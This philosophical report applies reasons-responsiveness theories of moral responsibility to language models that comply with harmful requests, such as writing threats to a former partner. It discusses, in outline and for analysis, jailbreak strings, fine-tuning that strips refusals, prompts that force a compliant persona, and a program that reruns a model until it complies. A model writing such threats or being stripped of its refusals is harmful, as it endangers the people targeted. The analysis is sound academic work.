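# Reasons-responsiveness and the moral responsibility of language models

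## What is being asked when a model is blamed for complying?

Reasons-responsiveness theories hold that people are morally responsible for their actions because they can recognise reasons and act on them. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed the most influential version, which was about human beings, in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). The question of responsibility now also comes up for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model complies with some requests and refuses others, and it can often give a reason for refusing. When it complies with a request it should have refused, people usually blame the user or the company, but some have begun to ask whether the model is also to blame.

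Suppose a user wants to frighten a former partner. The user asks a model to write a series of messages to that person, and states this aim in the request. The model writes the messages.

"The model is to blame" could mean that the model caused the text to exist, that it did something wrong, or that it deserves blame. Few people would dispute the causal claim, but it doesn't establish much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* points out that a young child can cause an outcome without meeting the general requirements for moral responsibility. An adult who does meet them may flip a switch and set off an explosion she had no reason to expect. She clearly caused the explosion, but she may not deserve blame for it.

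The claim of wrongdoing is ambiguous, because people apply standards to things as well as to agents. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, calls this thin normativity, meaning that an observer can mark an output as correct or incorrect, appropriate or inappropriate, without supposing that anyone is accountable for it. A thermometer that shows the wrong temperature, for example, has malfunctioned rather than made a mistake. The frightening messages clearly fail a moral standard. A harmful request here means one that there is sufficient moral reason to refuse, so compliance was the wrong output. This leaves open whether the model did wrong in the way a person does when breaking a duty.

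To be culpable is to deserve blame for a wrong, and blame is a response to someone. P. F. Strawson, whose 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment" shaped the modern debate, tied resentment to the demand for due regard that people make of one another. An excuse defeats resentment by showing that the person did not flout the demand on this occasion, perhaps because the injury was an accident. An exemption applies when nobody could reasonably make the demand of the individual at all, as with a small child. If the user had passed the messages off as lines for a stage thriller, someone might excuse the model. In this case the request states the purpose, so the argument is mostly about exemption.

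### How a model comes to comply or refuse

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next:

P(next token | tokens so far, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. It produces a refusal in the same way as a set of threats.

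The model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer and each token position it has a hidden state, a list of numbers that represents its input at that point. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that each layer takes the hidden state from the layer below and adds the output of an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of a small network. By the last token of a request, the hidden state can carry information about the whole request, including the stated wish to frighten someone.

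Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a huge body of human writing. At that stage it has no particular tendency to refuse anything, and a request for threats is simply text to continue. In instruction tuning, developers then show the model examples of requests with the replies they want, including refusals, and adjust the weights until such replies become probable. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own replies, a person or another program scores them, and the training procedure shifts the weights towards replies that score well. The tendency to refuse requests for threats is stored in the weights, along with everything else the model does, so developers don't have to write code that forbids threats.

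Developers have changed what they reward. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI traditionally trained its ChatGPT models to either comply fully or refuse outright, depending on the user's intent. That works badly when the intent is unclear. OpenAI's companion page of the same title gives the example of a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display, and who may be planning a holiday show or building explosives. With GPT-5, OpenAI moved to a method it describes as centred on the safety of the output instead of a two-way classification of intent. Either method should keep the model from writing the frightening messages. But the older method trains the model to track what the user wants, while the newer one trains it to track what the text could do, and this difference matters when asking which reasons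 a model responds to.

Several things besides training affect whether a model complies with a request. The company that runs a chat service usually places a system prompt before the conversation, with instructions about the model's role and limits. The software also wraps the user's words in a template of special marker tokens. Zhao and colleagues gave three open models a standard set of harmful requests with and without the markers that follow the user's words. The moral content of the requests was the same in both cases, but Llama 3 8B refused 96 per cent with the markers and 58.9 per cent without them. The fall was smaller for Llama 2 (100 to 85.3 per cent) and Qwen 2 (98 to 81.3 per cent).

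Many models now write out reasoning before they answer. A model might write that the user wants to frighten someone, describe how the message would affect the recipient, and then decline. The model generates this reasoning by the same next-token process as the reply, and the reasoning becomes part of the input from which it computes the reply.

The reply also depends on how the software chooses each token. It may always take the most probable one, or it may sample at random according to the probabilities, with settings that make improbable tokens more or less likely. Suppose that, for the request in our case, the first token of the reply begins a refusal with probability 0.97 and begins the requested messages with probability 0.03. If a thousand users send the same request, about thirty get a reply that starts to comply when the software samples with these probabilities, and none do when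 it always takes the most probable token.

### Control without the ability to do otherwise

Philosophers commonly give moral responsibility two conditions, one about knowledge and one about control. The control condition appears in Aristotle, who, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held that a voluntary action must originate in the agent. A driver whose arm jerks in a seizure makes the car swerve but doesn't control it in the required way.

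Most philosophers long took control to include the ability to do otherwise. Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, named this assumption the principle of alternate possibilities. Under this principle, people are responsible for an action only if they could have avoided it. If determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. Nobody may ever have been able to do otherwise, in which case the principle implies that nobody is responsible for anything.

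Frankfurt thought the principle was false and devised a type of example to show it. *Responsibility and Self-Expression* (Fischer, 1999) sets one of these examples in a voting booth.

1. Black, a neurosurgeon, has secretly put a device in Jones's brain. Just before Jones makes a choice, his brain shows an involuntary pattern of activity that reveals which way he is about to go, and the device watches for it.
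2. If the pattern shows that Jones is about to choose Bush, the device stimulates his brain so that he chooses Gore and votes for Gore.
3. If the pattern shows that he is about to choose Gore, the device does nothing.
4. Jones thinks seriously about the election, shows the Gore pattern, chooses Gore and marks his ballot. The device never acts.

Jones could not have voted for Bush or even chosen to. Yet he seems just as responsible for his vote as he would have been without the device in his head. Frankfurt argues that this is because the lack of an alternative played no part in leading Jones to act.

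There are two well-known objections. The first is that Jones did have an alternative of sorts, since his brain could have shown the other pattern. Fischer calls this a "flicker of freedom" and thinks it is too slight to matter, because the pattern is involuntary and Jones doesn't choose freely on the path where it occurs. It is hard to see how adding that path could make him responsible on the one he actually takes. The second objection is a dilemma. If the early pattern guarantees the choice, the example assumes determinism, and a critic who thinks determinism rules out responsibility won't grant that Jones is responsible. If the pattern doesn't guarantee the choice, Jones may still be able to choose Bush after showing the Gore pattern. Defenders have answered with more elaborate examples, and the debate continues. Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, adds that the case against the principle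 does not rest on these examples alone.

Jones lacks regulative control, which involves real access to alternatives. Fischer and Ravizza hold that responsibility requires only guidance control, which Jones has. Fischer gives a plainer illustration, a car with a hidden fault that would send it right if the driver tried to steer it anywhere else. The driver wants to go right, turns the wheel and goes right. He guides the car just as he would have guided one without the fault, though he could not have made it go left. He could still have tried to go left, whereas Black's device removes even Jones's ability to try to do otherwise.

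Jones and a man under hypnosis would each have done the same thing whatever reasons he had against it. Fischer and Ravizza distinguish them by the mechanism, the process that actually produced the action. Jones's was ordinary deliberation. Without the device, that deliberation would presumably have led him to vote for Bush if he had had a good enough reason to. On their account, an agent has guidance control when the action comes from the agent's own mechanism and that mechanism is what they call moderately responsive to reasons.

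The case of the frightening messages can include a counterpart to Black. Suppose the company running the chat service has installed a program that discards every refusal and reruns the model until it complies. The model complies on the first attempt, so the program never acts. If Fischer is right about Jones, the fact that the user would have received the messages anyway doesn't by itself settle whether the model is responsible. To judge that, we need to examine the process that produced the reply the user received.

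### Why put this theory to a computer?

If moral responsibility required the ability to do otherwise, there would be little to investigate, because a model seems to lack that ability. Its weights stay fixed while it answers, and with sampling switched off the same input should give the same text. Sampling adds chance, but a random draw doesn't look like control either.

Fischer designed his account so that neither fact would decide the matter. His position, which he calls semicompatibilism, is that responsibility is compatible with determinism even if determinism rules out the ability to do otherwise. He writes that our standing as responsible agents should not "hang on a thread", meaning that it should not depend on whether the laws of nature carry probabilities of 99 or 100 per cent. So it would be odd if a sampling setting could make a model a responsible agent or stop it from being one.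 He would also count it against a theory of responsibility if the theory required materialism about the mind to be false. By "mechanism" he means, roughly, the way an action comes about, which need not involve neurons.

Reasons-responsiveness is also an attractive criterion because researchers can test models for it. Whether a process responds to reasons depends partly on what it would do if the reasons were different. A researcher can give a model the same request a thousand times with one consideration changed and count the refusals, which nobody can do with a person like Jones.

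This is only a first step toward showing that a model is responsible. Fischer was thinking of people, and when he describes the value of acting freely, he contrasts it with being a robot. His account presupposes an agent who can recognise some reasons as moral reasons. It also requires the agent to have certain beliefs about its own agency, because those beliefs make a mechanism the agent's own. A model might fail to meet either of these requirements.

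### Culpable agent or agent-like tool

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026), a paper on language models and language games, finds two broad positions in the literature on moral agency in AI. Accommodating views hold that an AI system could in principle have the relevant capacities, including rationality and normative judgement, if its functional organisation were complex enough. Sceptical views hold that current systems lack something essential, such as consciousness, moral understanding or the ability to act for reasons rather than merely in line with them.

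In *Should we consider LLMs morally responsible for their actions?*, the blogger timfduffy makes the case that a model can be culpable. Models often use moral reasoning when they decide whether to refuse a questionable request, and whether an argument persuades them depends on how strong it is. Weights, context and randomness determine what a model does, just as genes, environment and randomness determine what a person does, and we still hold people responsible. Poor training or a jailbreak (a prompt built to get round a model's refusals) may leave a model less able to weigh moral reasons, but some people have a similar incapacity, and we adjust their accountability to match. On this view, the model that wrote the frightening messages could be blameworthy, though the blame would probably fall on the particular instance that answered, not on every copy of the model. The blogger is sceptical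 about desert, opposes using responsibility to justify punishing models, and says the post is based on a skim of the philosophical literature.

Keshet argues that language models are tools. On his account, responsibility requires an agent that can make commitments, take its actions as its own, and have thoughts that mean something to it. The apparent meaning of a model's output, like that of a thermometer reading, comes from the people who interpret it. He also argues that random variation between outputs is not choice, and that a model's written reasoning is more token production. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) similarly argues that a model people turn to for advice is a next-token predictor underneath its persona of a counsellor.

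Both sides hold people responsible. Keshet leaves responsibility with designers, deployers, users and institutions, and timfduffy thinks legal accountability should generally fall on the developer, the firm serving the model or the user. They also share much of their theory. Keshet cites Fischer and describes free will in terms of responsiveness to reasons and ownership of action, but he denies that models have either.

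Someone could also call the model a tool while conceding much more to it. *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?*, a forum post, grants that models can reason and that talk of what a model "wants" predicts its behaviour well. Until recently, anything that could give reasons could also be held to account for them, so nobody needed to ask whether something could have the first ability without the second. One commenter replies that models do, because they cannot make amends or bear a penalty and have no continuing existence as a coherent thing. On this view, a model is an agent-like tool in the full sense: we can usefully explain its behaviour by goals and reasons, but it is not a fit target of blame. Evidence that models respond to reasons would be a problem for Keshet but not for this version of the tool answer.

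## What does moderate reasons-responsiveness require?

Keshet denies that models respond to reasons, and timfduffy thinks they do. To settle this, we need to know how much responsiveness the theory requires. Fischer and Ravizza rejected both a strict standard and a lenient one in favor of a standard in between, which they called moderate reasons-responsiveness.

All three standards use the idea of a sufficient reason to do otherwise, which is a consideration or set of considerations strong enough to justify acting differently. Suppose a man is buying a second-hand bicycle. If the bicycle were stolen, he would have sufficient reason not to buy it. To find out how his way of deciding responds to reasons, we hold it fixed, imagine scenarios in which he has such a reason, and ask what he would do.

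These scenarios don't have to be open to him. A glass is fragile because it would break if dropped, and it is just as fragile in a locked cabinet where nobody can drop it. Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, treats responsiveness as a disposition of this kind. Jones, the voter with the device in his head, likewise kept his responsiveness, because the device closed off his alternative without changing how he actually decided.

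### Strong responsiveness

A mechanism is strongly responsive if, whenever it operates and there is sufficient reason to do otherwise, the agent recognises the reason, chooses to do otherwise and does otherwise. An agent can fall short by not recognising the reason, by recognising it but choosing against it, or by making the right choice but not carrying it out. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility*, a paper that tests Fischer and Ravizza's theory against research on autism, explains that they count the first as a failure of receptivity, the capacity to recognise considerations as reasons. They count the other two as failures of reactivity, the capacity to turn recognised reasons into choices and behaviour.

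The paper illustrates the problem with this standard using a shoplifter who knows that stealing is wrong but steals anyway, though his desire to steal isn't overwhelming. His mechanism is not strongly responsive, because he recognized a sufficient reason not to steal and didn't act on it. If responsibility required strong responsiveness, he would not be responsible for the theft. That seems wrong, since the theft is an ordinary case of weakness of will, and people often blame each other for weakness of will.

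The standard would excuse many others too. Anyone who does wrong has missed or ignored a sufficient reason to act otherwise, so the mechanism failed to respond on that occasion. People would be responsible for their good and harmless actions but for hardly any of their wrongs. Likewise, if a model writes the frightening messages after the user has stated the purpose, that already shows it isn't strongly responsive, and we wouldn't need to investigate further.

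### Weak responsiveness and strange patterns

The shoplifter is different from someone with a compulsion to steal. Russell (2002), in *John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza Responsibility and Control*, draws on their book to contrast a compulsive person, who acts the same way whatever reasons he is given, with a weak-willed person, who will refrain when given some reasons. A more lenient standard could be based on that difference.

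A mechanism is weakly responsive if there is at least one possible scenario in which it operates, there is sufficient reason to do otherwise, the agent recognises that reason, and the agent does otherwise. The shoplifter's mechanism is weakly responsive if he would have put the goods back had he seen a guard watching him. A true compulsive's mechanism is not, because the guard would make no difference. Fischer offered weak responsiveness as a "first approximation" in 1994, as McKenna notes in a 2005 paper on reactivity. Fischer and Ravizza also start with it in their book, then argue in the chapter *Moral Responsibility for Actions* that it is too weak.

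The difficulty is that a single scenario can be very odd. In the autism paper's example, a second shoplifter can resist his desire to steal in only one possible situation, where a teenager at the café next door is reading Charles Bukowski's novel *Ham on Rye*. The shoplifter would see this as a reason not to steal and would leave the goods alone. He is weakly responsive, but it is hard to believe that this makes him responsible for stealing when the café is empty. Fischer and Ravizza call this the problem of strange patterns.

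The problem also arises with good reasons, so it remains even if a teenager's choice of novel is no reason at all and the shoplifter therefore doesn't pass. Suppose a thief would refrain from stealing because the shopkeeper is poor, but only on Tuesdays. The shopkeeper's poverty is a real reason, but we would doubt that this thief understands why it is one.

Adding more scenarios doesn't help either. McKenna describes Edwina, who helps Edward and would have refused only if he had been wearing a Yankees hat, had just been singing a Beatles song, or had smelled of garlic. Three exceptions make no more sense than one, because Edwina needs some grasp of how reasons bear on one another, and no number of unconnected responses would show that she has it.

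### Receptivity and reactivity

Fischer and Ravizza's solution is to set separate standards for recognising reasons and for acting on them, with the stricter standard for recognition. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, set out the resulting theory in numbered clauses. To count as moderately reasons-responsive, a mechanism must pass two tests, and passing both is enough:

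1. Its receptivity is regular or better, and the reasons it takes in include some moral ones.
2. Its reactivity is weak or better, and the reasons it reacts to need not be moral.

Each half then has its own definition. Regular receptivity has two parts, and a mechanism needs both:

1. Some possible scenarios combine three features: (i) the agent has sufficient reason to do otherwise, (ii) the mechanism at work is of the same kind, and (iii) the agent recognises that reason.
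2. Across those scenarios, the agent's recognition of reasons forms an understandable pattern.

Weak reactivity takes only one possible scenario, but that scenario must meet four conditions:

1. The agent has sufficient reason to do otherwise.
2. The mechanism at work is of the same kind.
3. The agent recognises that reason.
4. Because of that reason, the agent chooses to do otherwise and does so.

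Weak reactivity is nearly the same as the earlier standard of weak responsiveness. The moderate standard therefore keeps that lenient test but also requires that the recognition of reasons follow an understandable pattern and include some moral reasons. Both definitions refer to "the same kind of mechanism," a phrase that is easier to apply to a shopper than to a language model.

Todd and Tognazzini explain the pattern clause with the example of a concert ticket. Suppose you buy a ticket to the Los Angeles Philharmonic for $50. If it had cost $5 million, you would have recognised the price as a sufficient reason not to buy it, which gives us one scenario of the required kind. But if it had cost $6 million, you would not have recognised the price as a sufficient reason. Unless something explains this difference, the way you decide looks mysterious, and they conclude that you are not responsible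 for buying the ticket even at $50.

Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, give a similar case with smaller sums. Eric sees the $1,000 price of a Super Bowl ticket as a reason against buying it, but would not have seen $1,001, $2,000 or $5,000 as one. He doesn't seem to understand why the $1,000 mattered. Fischer and Ravizza require an agent to see why one reason is stronger than another, and that if one reason is sufficient, a stronger one is too.

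They test whether a pattern is understandable by imagining an interview. A sane and reasonable third party asks the agent what would count as a reason in actual and hypothetical situations, then checks whether the answers are coherent, taking the agent's values and beliefs into account. Someone who has waited twenty years to hear a particular conductor may sensibly pay $800 for a ticket, while someone who dislikes orchestral music refuses to pay $20. The agent must be disposed to give an explanation but doesn't need to have one ready.

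The interviewer also checks that the pattern is at least minimally grounded in reality. A man who believes all his neighbours are robots might give consistent answers about when it is acceptable to hurt them, but consistency alone would not make him receptive to the reasons he actually has.

Fischer and Ravizza don't say how many reasons an agent may miss. "Everyone makes some mistakes", they write, and they leave it to judgement how much regularity to require. That is sensible for people, but it means the theory has no pass mark, such as recognising 90 per cent of the reasons in some test. Whether an agent qualifies depends on which reasons he misses and whether the misses make sense together. Because some misses are allowed, an agent who generally recognises reasons well can qualify even if he cannot see the one that counts against what he is doing. Todd and Tognazzini base their objection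 on such an agent.

Some of the reasons in the pattern must be moral. A man might understand prices, penalties and his own comfort perfectly well, yet never count another person's fear as a reason for anything. He could pass the ticket test at every price, but he could not recognise the demand for due regard that resentment involves. Psychologists test people's moral understanding by asking whether an act would still be wrong if someone in authority permitted it. Hitting a classmate would still be wrong, for example, but talking in class would not. The autism paper accepts that the test has problems, but treats success on it as evidence that a person is receptive to moral considerations.

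The last clause in the definition of weak reactivity is important because an agent can do the right thing without responding to a reason. A shoplifter who drops the goods because he sneezes, for example, has not reacted to a reason. Similarly, if a model refuses a harmful request only because the software happened to sample an improbable first token, the refusal does not satisfy the clause, even if the model had recognised the reason to refuse.

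### Why one reaction is enough

Moderate reasons-responsiveness requires an agent to recognise reasons in an understandable pattern, but to act on a reason in at least one possible scenario. That reason need not be moral and could be a fine, for example. Fischer and Ravizza defend this difference by claiming that reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that if a mechanism can react to one sufficient reason to do otherwise, it can react to every such reason.

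They start by asking whether a wrongdoer's mechanism had the power to recognise the reason he actually had and the power to react to it. The power to recognise reasons, which they call a "cognitive power", can be patchy. Someone who sees that $5 million is too much may not see that cruelty is wrong, so we need a whole pattern of recognition before it is plausible that the wrongdoer could have recognised this particular reason. They call the power to react an "executive power" and think of it as general, because turning a recognised reason into a choice is the same job whatever the reason is about. A single success therefore makes it plausible that he could have reacted to the reason he had.

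For comparison, a translator may know the Spanish word for trout but not the word for pike, so we learn little about her vocabulary from one correct answer. But if she can write down one word she knows, we assume she can write down any other she knows. If she left a blank for a word she knew, we would not conclude that she was unable to write it.

This explains why a non-moral reason is enough for the second half of the test. The weak-willed shoplifter would have put the goods back if a guard had been there, so he is able to put them back for a reason. He also recognises that stealing is wrong. If being able to react to one reason means being able to react to any, he was able to put them back because stealing is wrong, and he can't excuse himself by saying he was unable to.

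Coates and Swenson apply both halves of the test to Marcia, who promised to pick you up from the airport and never came. She has serious but not debilitating depression and had trouble getting off the couch. When she apologises, she says that she knew she ought to come and that she has been failing all her friends lately. Her recognition of the reason fits a pattern, so her depressed deliberation is regularly receptive. She would presumably have left the apartment if it were on fire, or if a credible caller had offered her $1 million to go out for an hour. Her deliberation is therefore weakly reactive, and she meets the responsiveness condition for being responsible for leaving you at the airport.

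Fischer and Ravizza accept the same result in a harder case. In *Replies* (2000), they discuss Fred, whose agoraphobia has kept him indoors for ten years. It made him miss his daughter's wedding, though he would have gone out to escape a raging fire. They say that his mechanism could have responded even to the wedding, and that he is morally responsible for staying at home. Fischer later added that an agent who can react to any reason may still find it very difficult on a particular occasion.

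They distinguish being responsible from being blameworthy, so they can hold Fred responsible without being inclined to blame him. Being responsible, in their sense, means being a fit candidate for attitudes such as resentment and gratitude, and people can be responsible for actions that deserve neither praise nor blame. They also assume that Fred did not bring the phobia on himself. When someone drinks until he can no longer respond to reasons, they trace his responsibility for what he then does back to the drinking.

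The argument for the claim that reactivity is all of a piece makes the claim plausible but doesn't prove it. The argument assumes that agents have a single general power to act on whatever reasons they recognise, and several philosophers reject that assumption. Fischer has said that he could give up the claim if necessary and keep the main parts of his theory.

### Ten requests and three imaginary models

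The models, requests and results in this example are invented. In a harmless version of the running case, a user asks for a series of frightening messages for a stage thriller, and three models, A, B and C, all write them. None of them had sufficient reason to refuse, so none has yet failed to respond to such a reason. We then change the request in ten ways, each of which gives the models sufficient reason to refuse. The first variant is the original case from the start of the report.

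For simplicity, suppose that the same kind of mechanism operates every time, that each model always gives the same answer to the same request, and that we know which reasons it recognises. Suppose also that when a model refuses, it does so for the reason given.

| Variant | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The user wants to frighten a former partner | Refuses | Recognises the reason, complies | Misses the reason, complies |
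| 2. As 1, and the former partner has asked for no more contact | Refuses | Recognises the reason, complies | Misses the reason, complies |
| 3. As 2, and a court has forbidden contact | Refuses | Recognises the reason, complies | Refuses |
| 4. As 3, and the user has already broken the court's order once | Refuses | Recognises the reason, complies | Misses the reason, complies |
| 5. The user wants to stop a witness from testifying | Refuses | Recognises the reason, complies | Misses the reason, complies |
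| 6. The user wants to extort money from a neighbour | Refuses | Recognises the reason, complies | Misses the reason, complies |
| 7. The user wants to drive a colleague out of a job | Refuses | Recognises the reason, complies | Misses the reason, complies |
| 8. The user wants to terrify a child | Refuses | Recognises the reason, complies | Misses the reason, complies |
| 9. As 1, but the user states the aim in obscure local slang | Refuses | Misses the reason, complies | Misses the reason, complies |
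| 10. The messages are for a play, but the company has told the model to answer only cookery questions | Refuses | Refuses | Misses the reason, complies |

Judging by ten requests, Model A is strongly responsive. Strong responsiveness requires refusing in every scenario where there is sufficient reason to refuse, so Model A might still fail on an eleventh request. It also meets the two easier standards. But Model A would never have written the messages in the original case, so there is no compliance to blame it for.

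Model C is only weakly responsive. It refuses once, in variant 3, where a court has forbidden contact. But it fails to recognize the reason to refuse in variant 4, where all the same reasons against writing the messages apply and the user has also broken the order. This is the same mistake as that of the ticket buyer, who refuses to pay $5 million but pays $6 million. An interviewer could not find an understandable pattern in the reasons model C recognizes, so it is not regularly receptive. On Fischer and Ravizza's theory, it therefore lacks guidance control when it complies in the original case.

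Model B is moderately responsive, although it complies with all nine harmful requests. It recognises the reason to refuse in nine of the ten variants, and eight of those reasons are moral. It misses only the reason given in slang it doesn't know, and an interviewer would easily understand why. Its single refusal, over a rule about cookery, is enough for weak reactivity. If a model that can react to one reason can react to any, Model B could also have refused to frighten the former partner.

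Model B passes the test even though it never acts on a moral reason. This may seem odd, but we would not excuse a man who fully understood that his cruelty was wrong and carried on anyway, yet stopped at once when his employer told him to. The verdict on model B depends on the assumption that obeying a cookery rule and refusing to terrify a child require the same capacity.

Models B and C each refuse one request in ten, so a researcher who only counted refusals would give them the same score. But on Fischer and Ravizza's theory, only one of them is moderately reasons-responsive, because the two models recognise different reasons.

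### Ownership

Even model B would need more than responsiveness for guidance control, because the mechanism it acts from must also be its own. A neurosurgeon could secretly stimulate a person's brain so that it recognised and reacted to reasons in the right pattern. Fischer thinks the person would still lack control, since the mechanism would not be the person's own. On his and Ravizza's account, people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for acting from it, usually gradually, as they grow up and receive a moral education. This requires that (1) they see that their choices and actions have effects in the world, (2) they accept that they are fair targets for attitudes such as resentment because of how they act, and (3) this view of themselves rests, in an appropriate way, on the evidence. They must actually have these beliefs and not just say the right things. Fischer has since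 said that he would consider dropping the second condition, which rules out a philosopher who acts and deliberates like anyone else but has sincerely concluded that nobody is ever a fair target of resentment.

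## What counts as the mechanism when a language model answers?

Both parts of the responsiveness test vary the reasons while holding the kind of mechanism fixed. For models A, B and C, we assumed that the same kind of mechanism ran every time, but for a real model we have to specify which process counts as the mechanism. In *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) considers it unclear how to identify the mechanisms behind an AI system's actions, and prefers to ask whether the system is committed to norms.

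### Fischer and Ravizza's answer

When the philosopher Michael Bratman asked Fischer and Ravizza how they tell one mechanism from another, they admitted that they had no "well worked-out theory". They rely on divisions that seem natural, try to apply them consistently, and invite readers to check whether they have succeeded. Their most important division is between ordinary practical reasoning and reasoning that someone has manipulated by implanting crucial inputs or processing the inputs electronically. This lets them say that Jones voted from ordinary deliberation, and that a different mechanism would have produced his vote if the device had acted.

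A supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* objects that Fischer and Ravizza have "no principled basis for mechanism individuation". In their example, Brown is addicted to a very pleasurable drug called Plezu, and would turn it down only if a strong reason gave him considerably more energy or focus. Fischer and Ravizza say that a different mechanism would then be operating. McKenna sees no basis for this, because we could just as well say that Brown has one mechanism, which reacts to strong reasons but not to weak ones. Fischer and Ravizza can't accept that description, since they hold that a mechanism able to react to one reason can react to any.

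Model B, which wrote threats on request but kept to the company's rule about cookery, raises the same problem. Following the company's rules and weighing harm to other people may be separate processes that share some weights. If so, we can't learn anything about the process that wrote the threats from the model's refusal over cookery.

Some philosophers have tried to supply the missing principle. Ishtiyaque Haji holds fixed the desire that moves the agent, everything that strengthens or weakens it, and the agent's scheme of values. A severe addict's craving gives way only to a few reasons, such as fear of immediate death, so on Haji's view the addict acts from a different kind of mechanism than other people do. *Moral Responsibility and Motivational Mechanisms* (2012) offers a common-sense account of the kinds of mechanism that motivate people. McKenna has sketched a standard based on how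 morally competent people interpret one another's actions as showing good or ill will. These proposals start from desires, motives or quality of will, and it is disputed whether a language model has any of them, so it is easier to start with the parts that engineers can identify.

### Five candidates

Consider an invented case in which the frightening messages came from a ghostwriting service. The company uses a system prompt to instruct the model to play a ghostwriter who never questions a client. The model writes out some reasoning and then the messages. A separate filter program searches the finished reply for words on a list of violent terms, finds none, and sends the reply to the user. Researchers then try the nine harmful variants from the earlier table, and their results depend on how much of the service they hold fixed.

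| What the researchers hold fixed | What they find | Moderately responsive? |
|---|---|---|
| The weights only | For almost any reason, some system prompt gets the model to recognise it and refuse | Yes, very easily |
| One pass through the network | Changing the request changes the probabilities for one token | The question hardly applies |
| The whole process from request to reply, including written reasoning, but without the ghostwriter prompt | The model recognises the reason in all nine variants and refuses seven | Yes |
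| The same process with the ghostwriter prompt | The model recognises none of the reasons and complies with all nine requests | No |
| The whole product, including the filter | The model complies every time, and the filter blocks two replies that contain listed words | No, since a word list doesn't recognise reasons in an understandable pattern |

The weights are too broad to count as the mechanism. They do nothing until software runs them, and they are more like a person's whole brain than like one piece of deliberation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) says that Fischer's mechanism includes only the features of the agent that played a causal role in the action. Suppose a model wrote messages meant to frighten someone's former partner. Researchers who held only the weights fixed could write a system prompt explaining why this is wrong, watch the model refuse,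 and attribute the refusal to the mechanism that wrote the messages.

A single pass is too small to count as the mechanism. The model needs about 400 passes to write a reply of 400 tokens, and no single pass produces a threatening message. Asking whether one pass responded to the former partner's fear is a bit like asking whether one muscle fibre responded to the candidates' policies when Jones marked his ballot.

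The whole process from request to reply is closer to what Fischer and Ravizza mean by a mechanism. That process should include the template of marker tokens around the user's words. Llama 3 8B refused far fewer harmful requests when Zhao and colleagues removed some of those markers. If we count the model with and without the markers as one mechanism, its pattern of refusals looks strange, because the markers are not a reason for or against anything. If we count them as two mechanisms, we need to test each one separately for reasons-responsiveness.

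The system prompt is the hardest part to classify, and the verdict in our example depends on whether it belongs to the mechanism. An employee whose manager tells him never to question a client can still deliberate, taking the instruction into account. A drug that dulled his sympathy would change how he deliberates. A system prompt could work in either way, and it reaches the model as tokens in both cases. Researchers can test which it does by giving the model increasingly strong reasons to drop the role. If the model stops playing the ghostwriter when a client wants to terrify a child, it was probably weighing the instruction against other reasons. If no reason makes any difference, the prompt has probably changed how the model weighs reasons, and we should treat it as part of the mechanism. The invented model didn't even recognise the reason to stop in the child's case, so the ghostwriter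 prompt belongs to the mechanism that wrote the messages, and that mechanism is not responsive to reasons.

The filter is easier to exclude from the mechanism, because it did not write the messages. It only read them and let them through. If we counted everything in the product as part of the mechanism, we would also have to count the program that discards refusals in the first version of the case. No product with that program could then be responsive, even if the program never had to act. Fischer avoids the same conclusion about Jones by setting the idle device aside. A company's choice of filters may still matter a great deal when we judge the company.

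The best candidate for the mechanism is the process that runs from the request to the finished reply, including any written reasoning. It also includes the system prompt, unless tests show that the model treats the prompt as one reason among others.

### Further training and manipulative prompts

Anyone who can download a model's weights can train it further. Suppose someone trains a copy on a few hundred examples of threatening messages until it no longer refuses to write them. The copy has the same architecture as the original, and most of its weights have barely changed.

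Fischer and Ravizza discuss a similar case about a person, Judith, who has always been peaceful. Without her knowledge, scientists implant a strong desire to be violent, and she hits a friend. She could have resisted the desire if that had been the only way to prevent nuclear annihilation, so the implanted mechanism can react to reasons. They still deny that she is responsible for the blow, because the mechanism is not her own, though she could become responsible later by accepting it as hers. They also think that Judith differs from Fred, whose agoraphobia presumably developed in a more ordinary way, although they call this distinction subtle.

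If we treat the retrained copy like Judith, it runs a different kind of mechanism from the original. Researchers must then test the copy itself, because the original's refusals aren't evidence that the copy could have refused. But Judith had her own character before the scientists interfered, whereas developers trained the model to refuse, using much the same methods as the person who later removed that tendency. It is hard to say why the developers' training creates the model's ordinary mechanism and the later training tampers with it.

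Derk Pereboom's manipulation argument raises a similar question about people. In his first case, manipulators control a man's decisions from moment to moment by stimulating his brain. In the second, they program him at the beginning of his life, and he then lives what seems to be a normal life until he commits a murder. According to *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Fischer holds that the man can be responsible in the second case but not in the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in 2006 Fischer instead considered the man responsible but not blameworthy in both cases. A developer's original training of a model resembles the second case. Later training by someone else falls between the two, and Fischer's distinction doesn't clearly settle that case.

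A manipulative prompt leaves the weights unchanged, but it may still change the process that produces the answer. Buckareff argues in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* that when one agent directly manipulates another, the manipulation changes the identity of the causal process it is part of. He thinks the resulting process is not an exercise of intentional agency at all.

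How far this applies to a model depends on what the prompt does. If a user falsely claims to be writing a stage thriller, the model may reason in its usual way from a false belief, or from whatever in a model corresponds to one. A person deceived like this still deliberates normally and may be excused because of their ignorance. But some jailbreaks add a string of apparently meaningless characters that makes refusal much less likely. The string gives the model no consideration to weigh, so it acts more like the electrodes. Both kinds of prompt arrive as text, so researchers can't tell them apart by how they reached the model.

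### Testing agents instead of mechanisms

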